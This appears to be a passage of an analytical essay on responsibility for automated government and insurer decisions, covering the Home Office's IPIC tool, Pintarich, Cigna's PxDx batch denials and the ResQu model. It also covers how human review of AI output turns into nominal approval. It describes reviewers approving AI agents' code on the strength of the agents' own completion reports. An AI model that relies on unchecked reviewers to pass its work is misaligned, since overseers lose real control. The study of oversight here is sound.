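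### Reasons in one direction only

IPIC follows written rules and involves no machine learning, but the same review screen could be used with an AI model. Under the rules for preparing to remove people from the country, a caseworker can accept a recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation, but to reject a recommendation the caseworker must pick a reason from a menu and update other case systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. The caseworker has 20 days to change a rejection but only 5 to change an acceptance.

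Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which first described these rules in October 2024, argued that they push officials towards accepting recommendations, because officials with backlogs and targets would find it easier to approve a recommendation than to examine it critically.

The Home Office disputes this. Its defence appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's freedom of information and data protection laws. The department said that a member of staff reviews every recommendation, and that it encourages staff to reject those they think inappropriate and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation also takes some work, because it has no effect until somebody enters the action in the main casework system. The department's training materials also give an innocent reason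 for asking staff to explain rejections, which is to find faults in the rules or the data.

The regulator accepted the department's account of the tool in a dispute about whether the department could black out parts of its manuals, so it did not have to decide whether staff reviewed cases properly. In August 2025, Privacy International asked the regulator to examine the tool under data protection law. The group's evidence is good on how the screens work but much weaker on how caseworkers behave, because a manual cannot show how often people accept recommendations they should reject. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists the tool among the AI and automated systems the government is trialling or using on migrants.

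Even if the rule changed nobody's behaviour, it would leave lopsided records. When caseworkers notice a mistake, they record a rejection with a reason, but when they miss one, they record a bare acceptance that looks the same as a correct one. A manager who judged the tool by its recorded faults would therefore see only those that staff had caught. Even the record of a rejection may be thin, since caseworkers can choose "reason not listed" and leave the comment box blank.

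The gap grows over time. Privacy International understands from the department's data protection assessment that the tool keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data. Someone reviewing an old case could learn that a caseworker accepted a recommendation, but not what the caseworker saw on the screen, unless the main case files still held it.

In the housing case, whoever designed the agency's review screen made the hidden choice. Suppose that person let caseworkers confirm a refusal with one button but made them fill in a form to overturn it. The screen's specification would show this choice, but an investigator who read only the log of a single case would see an empty reasons field and might blame the caseworker for leaving it empty. Requiring a reason for every confirmation would ensure that the field was filled in, though staff in a hurry could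 paste in the same sentence each time.

### When the law supplies the decision-maker

A refusal must normally come from an official with the legal power to refuse. Some Australian statutes meet this requirement with a legal fiction. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for instance, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the head's own.

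When the law names an official as the decision-maker, the person affected knows whose decision it is and whom to challenge. But that official may never have heard of the case, and the people who shaped the result by writing or approving the program's rules are not named. To find them, an investigator needs the document that authorised the program, the version that ran on the day of the decision and the instructions given to its programmers.

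Where no such statute applies, Australian courts have looked for a human mind behind the decision. The leading case, the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), concerned a letter template, not AI. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request entered some details into a template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, which it described as including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid in full by the deadline, but in 2016 the office would waive only a very small part of the interest.

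Pintarich argued that the office had already waived it and could not decide the same question twice. All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them still ruled against him. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, they held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was the outward expression, but nobody had gone through the mental process.

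Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the two-part test describes what generally happens, but that a person can decide without explicit mental engagement, and can decide something other than what they intended. Pintarich also had no warning that no one had made a decision. LegalWise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports the majority's reply to the worry that people could no longer trust official letters, which was that such a data-entry error was unlikely to happen often. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

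Pintarich lost on evidence from the tax office's own files. Three days before the letter, the officer had written a note that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. The officer also testified that he had decided nothing, because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. Pintarich had the letter but no way of seeing any of this. The test therefore favours whoever holds the internal record. If an Australian agency sent out a refusal that no official had considered, and no statute treated the computer's output as a decision, someone in the claimant's position might even have to show that there was a decision before she could challenge it.

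An institution can also obscure who decided by defining "decision" narrowly. The Home Office told Privacy International that IPIC plays no part in deciding what bail conditions a migrant must meet, yet one set of IPIC rules recommends people for digital reporting. According to Privacy International, the duty to report is the bail condition and digital reporting is only a way of carrying it out, so the denial can be literally true. The regulator accepted that the tool merely suggests which cases to prioritise. Privacy International replies that a recommendation for a particular action leads to that action. Both descriptions fit the same process, and the choice between them would matter much less if a record listed each recommendation beside what staff did next.

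### Owners who cannot stop the system

Suppose the agency has an AI oversight committee, and one of its members is the official owner of the housing model. The committee meets every three months and receives figures on refusals. But only the procurement department can suspend the contract, and only the policy team can move the cut-off. If the company's warning reached the owner, the owner could only forward it and ask for a discussion.

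Nguyen and colleagues use "nominal responsibility" for cases like this, where someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. They found only three passages about it in the papers they studied and three in their interviews, compared with 54 and 16 about the opacity of AI systems. These counts measure how often a condition came up in their material, so nominal responsibility may be far more common in practice than they suggest.

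The committee's minutes are a poor place to look for who decided. A minute that the committee "noted the error rate" is evidence that members saw a figure, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have acted on it or who, if anyone, argued for keeping the cut-off. It would be more informative to check the contract's suspension clause, the agency's written delegation of powers, the list of accounts that can switch the model off, and any refused requests to stop the system.

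Titles can also mislead. In IPIC, a "manager" is a user whose access level lets them set up groups of caseworkers and allocate recommendations to them. The title does not indicate seniority, so an investigator who saw it in a log could wrongly assume that a senior official had taken charge.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, suggests identifying which judgments need a particular person who can explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting it. Ye's examples come from academic reviewing and journalism, but the same four requirements can be used to check any owner. The owner of the housing model might be able to explain the reasoning, but the agency gave the power to correct the result to other people.

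### A catalogue of conditions

Nominal responsibility is one of the 20 conditions on Nguyen and colleagues' list. They searched a research database in March 2026 for papers on AI and unaccountability, and kept 15 papers after screening the 472 results, following up citations and reading the most promising papers in full. They drafted a list of seven conditions from the first two papers and revised it as they read the rest. They changed it again after applying it to interviews with 13 technical specialists, 7 lawyers and 7 people who work on the social side of AI. The final framework sorts the 20 conditions into nine categories.

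| Category | Why nobody can be held to account |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, companies or chains of AI agents, or powerful firms escape the rules |
| Sanction incapacity | The actor is beyond the reach of any penalty, as software is |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or practitioners do not know them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a decision, dataset or person |
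| Moral incapacity | The actor lacks capacities that blame presupposes |
| Temporal rationalisation | The system outpaces its overseers, or knowledge of it decays over time |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame, defer to the system, treat it as a person, or have responsibility without authority |
| Ideological rationalisation | Organisations present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
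| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed and profit come before accountability |

The categories reinforce one another. Commercial secrecy, for example, makes a system harder to understand, which makes it harder to supervise in real time. The researchers found 13 possible links and kept the 8 supported by at least three passages.

Twenty interview passages concerned practitioners who had no contact with the standards that applied to them, which none of the academic papers discussed. Organisations portraying AI as ungovernable came up in 27 passages from the papers but only 4 from the interviews. Scholars may notice rhetoric that practitioners take for granted, or they may overestimate its importance, and the study does not show which. The interviews came from a broader project whose questions did not cover every condition, and a single researcher coded all the transcripts, though colleagues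 reviewed the categories.

The framework also ranks the conditions by how hard they are to remove. An organisation can deal with confusion among its own teams by assigning responsibilities clearly and tracking them. Overcoming the pressure for profit would require new incentives, which firms that benefit from the present ones are likely to resist. Software's inability to feel remorse cannot be removed at all. Most of the arrangements in the housing case are among the easier ones to remove, because a new contract, a different review screen or a proper delegation of powers would largely fix them.

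### Concealment or division of labour

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for the wrong committed when someone responsible for a matter hands part of it to a technology or process, then lets that technology or process keep others from demanding an account when things go badly. An agency would be doing this if it wanted to refuse more claims, let a model produce the refusals and answered every complaint with "the system flagged your claim". It would only be delegating work if it relied on the model because the model was more accurate than its staff, and answered questions about the cut-off.

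Nguyen and colleagues summarise Dan Davies's "accountability sink" as a system, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, that absorbs blame so that nobody can identify who must answer. A sink can keep working after the people who built it have left, whereas agency laundering needs someone to carry it out. The two often occur together. Nguyen and colleagues pair the sink with "rationalised unaccountability", in which organisations exploit such a structure by presenting AI as objective and free of human influence. They also distinguish deliberate failures, such as shifting blame, from unconscious ones, such as deferring to a system, and from failures by default, where people do not know the standards.

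The structure alone is weak evidence of intent to hide who decided, because each of these arrangements has an ordinary use. Confidentiality protects a supplier's work from competitors. A fixed cut-off helps an agency treat similar claims alike. Reasons for rejections help programmers find mistakes, and a legal fiction gives people a decision to appeal against. How an institution responds to questions is better evidence of its intent.

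The Home Office's conduct is hard to classify on this basis. The department released parts of IPIC's user guides only after almost a year, a complaint and a formal notice from the regulator. Privacy International concludes that opacity is part of the tool's design. The department says people could use the redacted details to avoid enforcement, and the regulator, having read the full documents, agreed that this was likely enough to justify the redactions. The department may have wanted to hide its enforcement criteria without wanting to hide who made decisions, but the effect is much the same for a migrant trying to find out why an official chose their case.

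In the housing case, timing makes the judgement easier. Until the company's warning arrived, the agency had an ordinary but flawed division of labour. If the policy team read the warning, kept the cut-off and let caseworkers go on telling claimants that the system had flagged them, the arrangement became a way of avoiding questions. The evidence would be the email, the date someone opened it and the replies. The agency can find out whether it has built a sink by checking whether a claimant who asks "why 70?" can get the question to the people who chose the number. Intent matters for blame, but this check doesn't require examining anyone's motives.

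### Who chose what in the housing case

The table lists the choices behind the refusal, including the hypothetical ones above. It assumes a log of inputs, model version, settings, output and clicks.

| Choice | Who made it | Does a typical log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating every employer as current until it reports a leaving date | Engineer at the software company | No, only the version number |
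| Setting the cut-off at 70 | Policy team | The figure, but not who chose it or why |
| Keeping 70 after the warning | Policy team | No, because an unchanged setting leaves no new entry |
| Adding a suggested refusal to the score | The agency, when it commissioned the system | The suggestion, but not the choice to make one |
| Asking for reasons only when staff overturn a refusal | Designer of the review screen | No, only an empty field |
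| Giving the model's owner no power to suspend it | Senior managers who delegated the powers | No |
| Confirming this refusal | Caseworker 117 | Yes, with the time but no reasons |
| Approving the batch of 412 | Manager | Yes, with the date |

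## Does a recorded human approval show that a person decided?

Caseworker 117's click on 9 April and the manager's signature on 30 April are the human choices that a typical log captures best. The agency would produce these records if anyone asked whether a person had decided the claim. But neither is evidence that anyone opened the file, and an institution with many cases may give its reviewers little chance to study each one.

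### Authority without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that somebody is responsible for a decision only if they have both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Authority means that the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whatever they know about the case. Capacity means that they can work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system got from there to its result, and how that result might be wrong. Expertise alone doesn't provide this, since an expert also needs time, attention and access to the underlying documents. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision D has taken effect and no person or body E had both:

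Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

The paper is about software companies where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and an engineer approves it for release. It compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with H, the number a reviewer can properly check in that time. While G is no higher than H, the reviewer can examine every decision. As G rises, the reviewer has less time for each one. Romanchuk and Bondar think that when G passes some multiple of H, which they call τ, the decision stops being based on checking. The reviewer then approves based on whatever is quickest to read, such as a green tick from the automated tests.

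Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a housing claim properly. A caseworker can check 42 claims in a seven-hour day, so H is 42. If the agency sends 420 claims a day, the caseworker has one minute for each, which is enough to read the score but hardly enough to compare payslips with payroll data. The manager is in a worse position, because checking the batch of 412 refusals at ten minutes each would take almost ten working days.

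The log would look the same in every case. Romanchuk and Bondar find the same problem in software companies. After a failure, an investigator can follow the trail from the engineer to the tests, and from the tests to the AI agent's own report that it had finished, without finding anyone who both authorised the change and understood it. This can happen even when every part worked as its designers intended.

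Organisations often respond to such failures by adding more automated checks, which Romanchuk and Bondar think makes matters worse. Reviewers then have more check results to read in the same amount of time, and a result is quicker to read than code. They may eventually stop opening the code at all. If the housing agency bought a second model to confirm the first one's suggestions, its caseworkers would probably open fewer payslips.

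### Who controls the queue

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is structural and untested. They report no measurements of reviewers and say they need none, because for any fixed H some value of G will be high enough to cross the threshold. That follows only if there is a threshold, which they assume. A caseworker with 420 claims could check 42 properly instead of spending a useless minute on each. They might choose those with scores just above the cut-off, where mistakes are most likely, and approve the rest without checking. The caseworker would then have understood a tenth of the decisions, although an investigator couldn't tell which tenth from a list of clicks.

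Many institutions can also control G and H. AI agents can produce code faster than a company can hire engineers to read it, but a housing agency receives only as many claims as people make, and it could employ ten caseworkers instead of one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an argument much like Romanchuk and Bondar's, in which review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. The argument requires an open population of submitters who can easily expand their output, a condition that benefit claims hardly fit. If caseworkers have one minute per claim, somebody set the staffing level and may well have had the authority to change it and a good idea of the consequences. That person is plainly responsible for the workload, even if there is a responsibility vacuum around a single refusal it produced.

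Romanchuk and Bondar also treat the workload as a choice in the remedies they propose. An organisation can limit the flow of decisions to what its staff can check. It can let the system decide and accept the consequences as an organisation, though they say the legal framework for this is largely undeveloped. Or it can make somebody answerable for the results of a whole batch or system, much as financial regulators make named senior managers answerable for parts of a bank.

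A batch owner needs evidence about the batch. Suppose that instead of signing all 412 refusals unread, the manager checks 42 of them at random. If one refusal in five is wrong, the sample should contain about eight mistakes and will almost certainly contain some. If only four of the 412 are wrong, the chance of finding even one is about 35 per cent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which is about measuring the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb for anyone who wants to skip review: the number of audits completed without finding a mistake should equal three divided by the highest acceptable error rate, or about 300 audits for a rate of 1 per cent. A manager with this evidence could answer for the agency's error rate but could not explain why this woman lost her benefit, so someone would still have to reopen her claim when she complained.

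### 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. Mismatches go to staff doctors called medical directors. Former employees said the directors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One of them said, "We literally click and submit."

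PxDx matches claims against a list, and the reporters described no machine learning. In response to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is even an algorithm. The case is still good evidence about approvals, because a doctor who doesn't open the file exercises equally little judgement whether the suggestion comes from a list or a model.

One Cigna director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or roughly 3,000 per working day. At ten minutes a claim, that is about 72 times as many as one person could check. ProPublica knew the figure because Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared. Nothing in a single signed denial distinguished it from a careful one, but the totals show that the director could not have reviewed every file carefully. Romanchuk and Bondar are therefore right about single approvals but too pessimistic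 about records in bulk. Timing, too, is useful mainly as evidence that a review did not happen. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who spent twelve minutes on one may not have read it either.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the reviews came after treatment, no patient was denied care. It also said that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The company had weighed human review against its cost, and Muney said that reviewing the claims by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

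A Cigna presentation from 2014 offers better evidence of people deciding. Officials were considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that the company would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it would previously have paid, save about $2.4 million and create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The officials knew what they were choosing and had the power to choose otherwise, although the medical directors' names went on the letters.

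Cigna could also expect few corrections from outside, since it estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, which had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency that van Terheyden's doctor suspected.

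The patients' lawsuit depends partly on whether signing counts as deciding. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading, holding that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

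At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, and no court has yet decided whether they are. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gave a trial date of 30 November 2027. By that August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

Three of the six patients had already lost their claims about the use of PxDx because of Cigna's own records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these patients' files contained none. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose the system's role, but they had no evidence to counter the missing letters.

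### How often reviewers disagree

Researchers sometimes judge human review by how often reviewers override the system. The research group AlgorithmWatch has reported very low override rates for some public risk tools. In Catalonia, prison staff disagreed in about 3 per cent of cases with a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. In Poland, a scoring system assigned unemployed people to categories, and job-centre clerks changed the category in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

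These figures are suggestive, but a careful reviewer of a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time would also override it in about 3 per cent of cases. It matters more whether the reviewer overrides the tool when it is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues could examine this in 2020 because a technical fault had caused a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display wrong scores for some calls about possible neglect or abuse. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information about the families besides the score, whereas the housing caseworker would have such information only by opening the payslips.

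This result is more encouraging than most. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Green also argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm even if everyone follows it, because it makes governments feel safe adopting a tool and reduces the pressure on the people who sold it and the officials who chose it. In the housing case, the policy team could defend a poor cut-off by pointing out that a caseworker checks every refusal.

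However, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses controlled, mostly artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. An official who knows the local employers may check claims better than a laboratory volunteer, or may do worse on the three-hundredth claim of the day.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops that give some idea of how people oversee an AI system when they aren't rushed. Participants with relevant expertise oversaw a system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, which is a sound way to form an independent view but saves no time. They then suggested concentrating on the tests that mattered most or where they expected the system to do badly, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers.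 One group wanted to look for students who had failed because the system gave them too few points. Both approaches differ from approving each result in turn without examining it.

Reviewers' beliefs about a system also affect whether they check its output. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers of draft briefs could catch a wrong figure by looking up the line it came from. The true rate of defective drafts was 30 per cent. When the instructions gave that rate, all 40 reviews included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave a rate of 3 per cent, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft but led to 135 minutes of repairs later, under the experiment's assumptions about how much work a mistake causes.

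Across all three versions of the experiment, reviewers corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where they looked up no such line. The set-up was artificial, with the penalty for each missed error fixed by a prompt, so the figures may not apply to tired officials. But the result gives investigators a reason to examine which documents a reviewer opened and what managers had told reviewers to expect. An agency that tells its caseworkers the model is hardly ever wrong is partly responsible if they stop checking.

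### Measuring the reviewer's share

Override rates are crude, and two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to replace them with a measure of how much the person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event whose outcome is certain has none. Let Y be the system's output and X the person's action. When the person has the final say, the person's share of responsibility is

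Share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H stands for entropy, not the reviewer's capacity. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's output is known. The share is 0 if the output lets an observer predict the action perfectly, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

Suppose a system recommends "yes" and "no" equally often, and the reviewer overrides 2 per cent of recommendations of either kind. The reviewer's answers are also evenly split, so H(X) is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

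−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

The reviewer's share of causal responsibility is therefore about 14 per cent. Douer and Meyer do not claim to measure blame. They also assume that the reviewer's behaviour is stable over time, and tiredness or practice would make that assumption false.

In the main example of Douer and Meyer's model, the person and the system's designers want the same things. The person's share of responsibility drops below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling cases apart, because a rational reviewer defers to a much more accurate system. Douer and Meyer conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the person may hold the formal role and contribute almost nothing.

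The measure is seriously flawed as a test of whether someone exercised judgement, because it counts any departure from the system's output as a contribution, however foolish. A reviewer who overrides 10 per cent of recommendations at random has a share of 47 per cent, and one who ignores the system and tosses a coin has a share of 100 per cent. A conscientious reviewer who reads every file and finds two errors in a hundred has a share of only 14 per cent. An agency could therefore meet a target for its caseworkers' scores by telling them to choose at random.

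In a laboratory experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), volunteers sorted items with help from classification systems of varying quality. A theoretical model of responsibility generally predicted their measured shares well, along with their own sense of how much they had contributed. The exception was volunteers who were poor at the task but had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took on a larger share of responsibility than was optimal.

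The result also depends on which cases the analyst counts. The housing caseworker sees only claims with a suggested refusal, so the model's output never varies and knowing it removes no uncertainty about the decision. If the caseworker overrides 2 per cent of these suggestions, the formula gives the caseworker a share of 100 per cent. Suppose the model flags one claim in ten, and the analyst also counts the claims below the cut-off, which the agency grants automatically. The caseworker's share is then about 3 per cent, although the caseworker has made the same decisions.

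An average is no use for judging a single refusal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other scores how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available option. In the paper's example, an operator dismissed an alert about a danger that turned out to be real. The probability of danger was 72 per cent based on the alert alone, 1 per cent based on what the operator had observed, and 8 per cent when the two were properly combined. Dismissing the alert was therefore entirely reasonable, and the operator had supplied 79 per cent of the information.

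The second measure partly repairs the flaw, because a random override will often score close to zero for reasonableness. But an investigator needs to know what the operator had observed and how serious each kind of mistake would be, and an ordinary log of recommendations and clicks contains neither.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in the caseworker's position. They take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, but Elish pointed to the automation that had left pilots with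 little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

Douer and Meyer also warn that an organisation may unjustly expose a person to legal liability and self-blame by wrongly saying they were in control of something they barely influenced.

Experiments suggest that professionals risk more blame if they disagree with an AI system. In a study published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had used no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist did not clearly fare better than with no AI. Jurors reacted less strongly to the disagreement if they were told how often the system raised false alarms. Those who were not told may have assumed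 that the radiologist had ignored a warning that was almost certainly right.

Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung found in 2020 that when a conversation with AI-suggested replies went badly, people shifted some of the responsibility from their human partner to the AI. But these were low-stakes chats between strangers who had no professional duty to get the answer right, so the radiology study is closer to an official's situation.

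Officials who expect to be treated like the radiologist have a reason to agree with the system regardless of the merits of the case. A housing caseworker who wrongly overturns a refusal has acted alone against an approved model and left a form explaining why, while one who wrongly confirms a refusal has only a click on file, like everyone else. An investigator should therefore be cautious about treating a long run of agreement as a sign that staff thought the model was right.

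### Telling review from assent

Some additions to the log would make an approval more informative. Each would also leave something open.

| Addition to the log | What an investigator could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the case | Whether there was time to read the file | Whether the reviewer spent it reading |
| Documents opened | Whether the payslips were on screen before the refusal | Whether the reviewer understood them |
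| A view recorded before the score appears | Whether the reviewer reached their own conclusion, and whether the score changed it | Whether that first view was more than a guess |
| Reasons for accepting, as well as for rejecting | Which evidence the reviewer claims to have relied on | Whether the reviewer pasted in a stock sentence |
| Workload that day | How far G exceeded H, and so what the agency made possible | How the reviewer divided the time |

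The log entries are more informative together than any one is alone. If caseworker 117 approved the refusal after forty seconds, with no documents opened and 400 claims in the queue, that would be strong evidence that the caseworker did not review it, and the investigator would turn to whoever set the workload. If the approval took forty seconds with only 20 claims in the queue, the investigator would turn back to the caseworker. Each approval must also identify the exact action it covers, or nobody could match these details to the letter the claimant received.

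Recording the caseworker's view before the score appears is the most revealing addition, because it shows what the person thought without the system, which Douer and Meyer need for a single case. It also takes the most time. The caseworker has to do the full ten minutes' work, as the graders in the workshops did, so an agency might require it only for a random sample of claims. If caseworkers wanted to grant a fifth of the sampled claims and then refused nearly all of them after seeing the score, the agency would know that the score was changing their decisions. It would still have to find out whether the score or the caseworkers' first views had been right.

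An agency can also test its reviewers directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests having people evaluate real past cases with ample time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. It recommends a maximum load for each reviewer as well. If the queue exceeded it, the system would have to slow down or pause less urgent work, or the organisation would have to add reviewers. If the housing agency had planted 20 true claims with scores above 70 and its staff had refused 19 of them, the agency could hardly have kept describing their clicks as a safeguard. But the test would not establish what caseworker 117 did with this particular claim.

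Agreement with a machine can be a real decision. Ye gives the example of an academic reviewer who adopts an AI-written criticism after independently assessing it and concluding that it is correct. A record of where the criticism came from cannot establish whether the reviewer made that judgment, so somebody has to ask the reviewer to defend it. If a tribunal asked caseworker 117 why a second employer in March meant hidden income, an answer about the payslips would be better evidence of a decision than the approval click. The answer "the score was 78" would be good evidence that the caseworker had not made one.

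## What must be recorded to keep responsibility traceable?

Of the eight choices behind the claim's refusal, a typical log fully records only the caseworker's confirmation and the manager's approval. People made the other six before the claim arrived, in meetings, contracts and software specifications. To recover all eight, the agency needs records of how it acquired the system, how the system ran, and how staff reached this decision.

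### Records from the first proposal onwards

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether the decision was right. They check whether the proper official made it, considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and avoided any appearance of bias. A reviewer can check much of this in an automated process without understanding how the model works, by examining the factors its designers selected, the training data, the data used in the decision and the outputs that staff relied on. Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if the organisation keeps the records needed for this examination.

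Their framework begins with commissioning, when managers define the problem, assess the likely effects and buy the system. For the housing agency, this stage would produce minutes of the meeting where managers asked for a suggested refusal as well as a score, and a contract, which should let the agency demand information from the software company. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because it came from a third party and involved protected intellectual property.

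The next stage is model building, from collecting data to testing. Developers should record the options they rejected and the stand-ins they chose for things they could not measure directly. The software company used the absence of a leaving date as a stand-in for still having a job, and that choice led to the woman's score of 78.

The decision-making stage covers deployment, use and consequences. Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what staff actually do, since daily practice tends to differ from the manual. A copy of the agency's instruction to open the payslips does not show that anyone opened them. Records of consequences would include how many refusals the agency later reversed at each score. The agency could have used these figures to check the company's warning that one in five claims just above the cut-off was true. The last stage, investigation, adds records of audits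 and of what the organisation disclosed to whom.

Organisations often lack these records because staff do not realise that a meeting or a design choice will matter to an inquiry, a problem Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". An incomplete record may also mislead an inquiry about which part of the process was responsible. For example, a log that begins with the caseworker's click makes the caseworker look like the source of the refusal.

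The framework is a way to decide what to keep, and it leaves the format open. The records should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the person who may demand an account. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, similarly considers transparency useful only so far as it serves accountability.

Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), explains what should connect the records. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, traces the term to logistics, where it meant following goods through production. Kroll uses it to mean establishing how a computer system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. A log entry reading "cut-off 70" shows none of this by itself. If the entry is linked to the policy team's memorandum, a reader can find the official aim of catching false claims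 and the savings target that kept the figure low. Some software standards are just as ambitious. One technical report defines traceability as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". But *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that the traced record cannot settle whether an element has done so. A reader who finds the savings target still has to judge whether it justified refusing true claims.

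### Approvals in the same log as the software

The records that Cobbe and colleagues describe could be spread across a dozen filing systems. Ojewale and colleagues propose putting references to them in one log, along with the technical events. Their design is for large language models, which generate text, but it would also suit the agency's scoring model. The table summarises what they would log at each stage.

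| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Sources and filtering of the data, training runs, test results | Approval to start, exceptions for particular data, release |
| Choosing a model | Name, version, supplier, licence limits | Who owns the system, intended and excluded uses |
| Adapting and testing it | Dataset version, settings, instructions to the model, test results | Approval of the data, release and its conditions |
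| Deployment | Version now live, changes of settings, withdrawals | Permission to go live, limits such as a pilot area |
| Operation | Requests and responses, signs of declining performance, incidents | Who looked into a problem, what they consulted, what they decided |

The log records human decisions as three types of event. An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation states that something is true, such as that testing is complete. Each record must include its owner, a reason, any limits and references to supporting documents.

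Recording both kinds of event in one sequence lets an investigator compare them. Suppose a technician set the cut-off to 70 on 3 September and the head of policy approved it on 10 September. Each entry would look routine in a separate file, but together they show that the agency refused claims for a week under a rule nobody had authorised.

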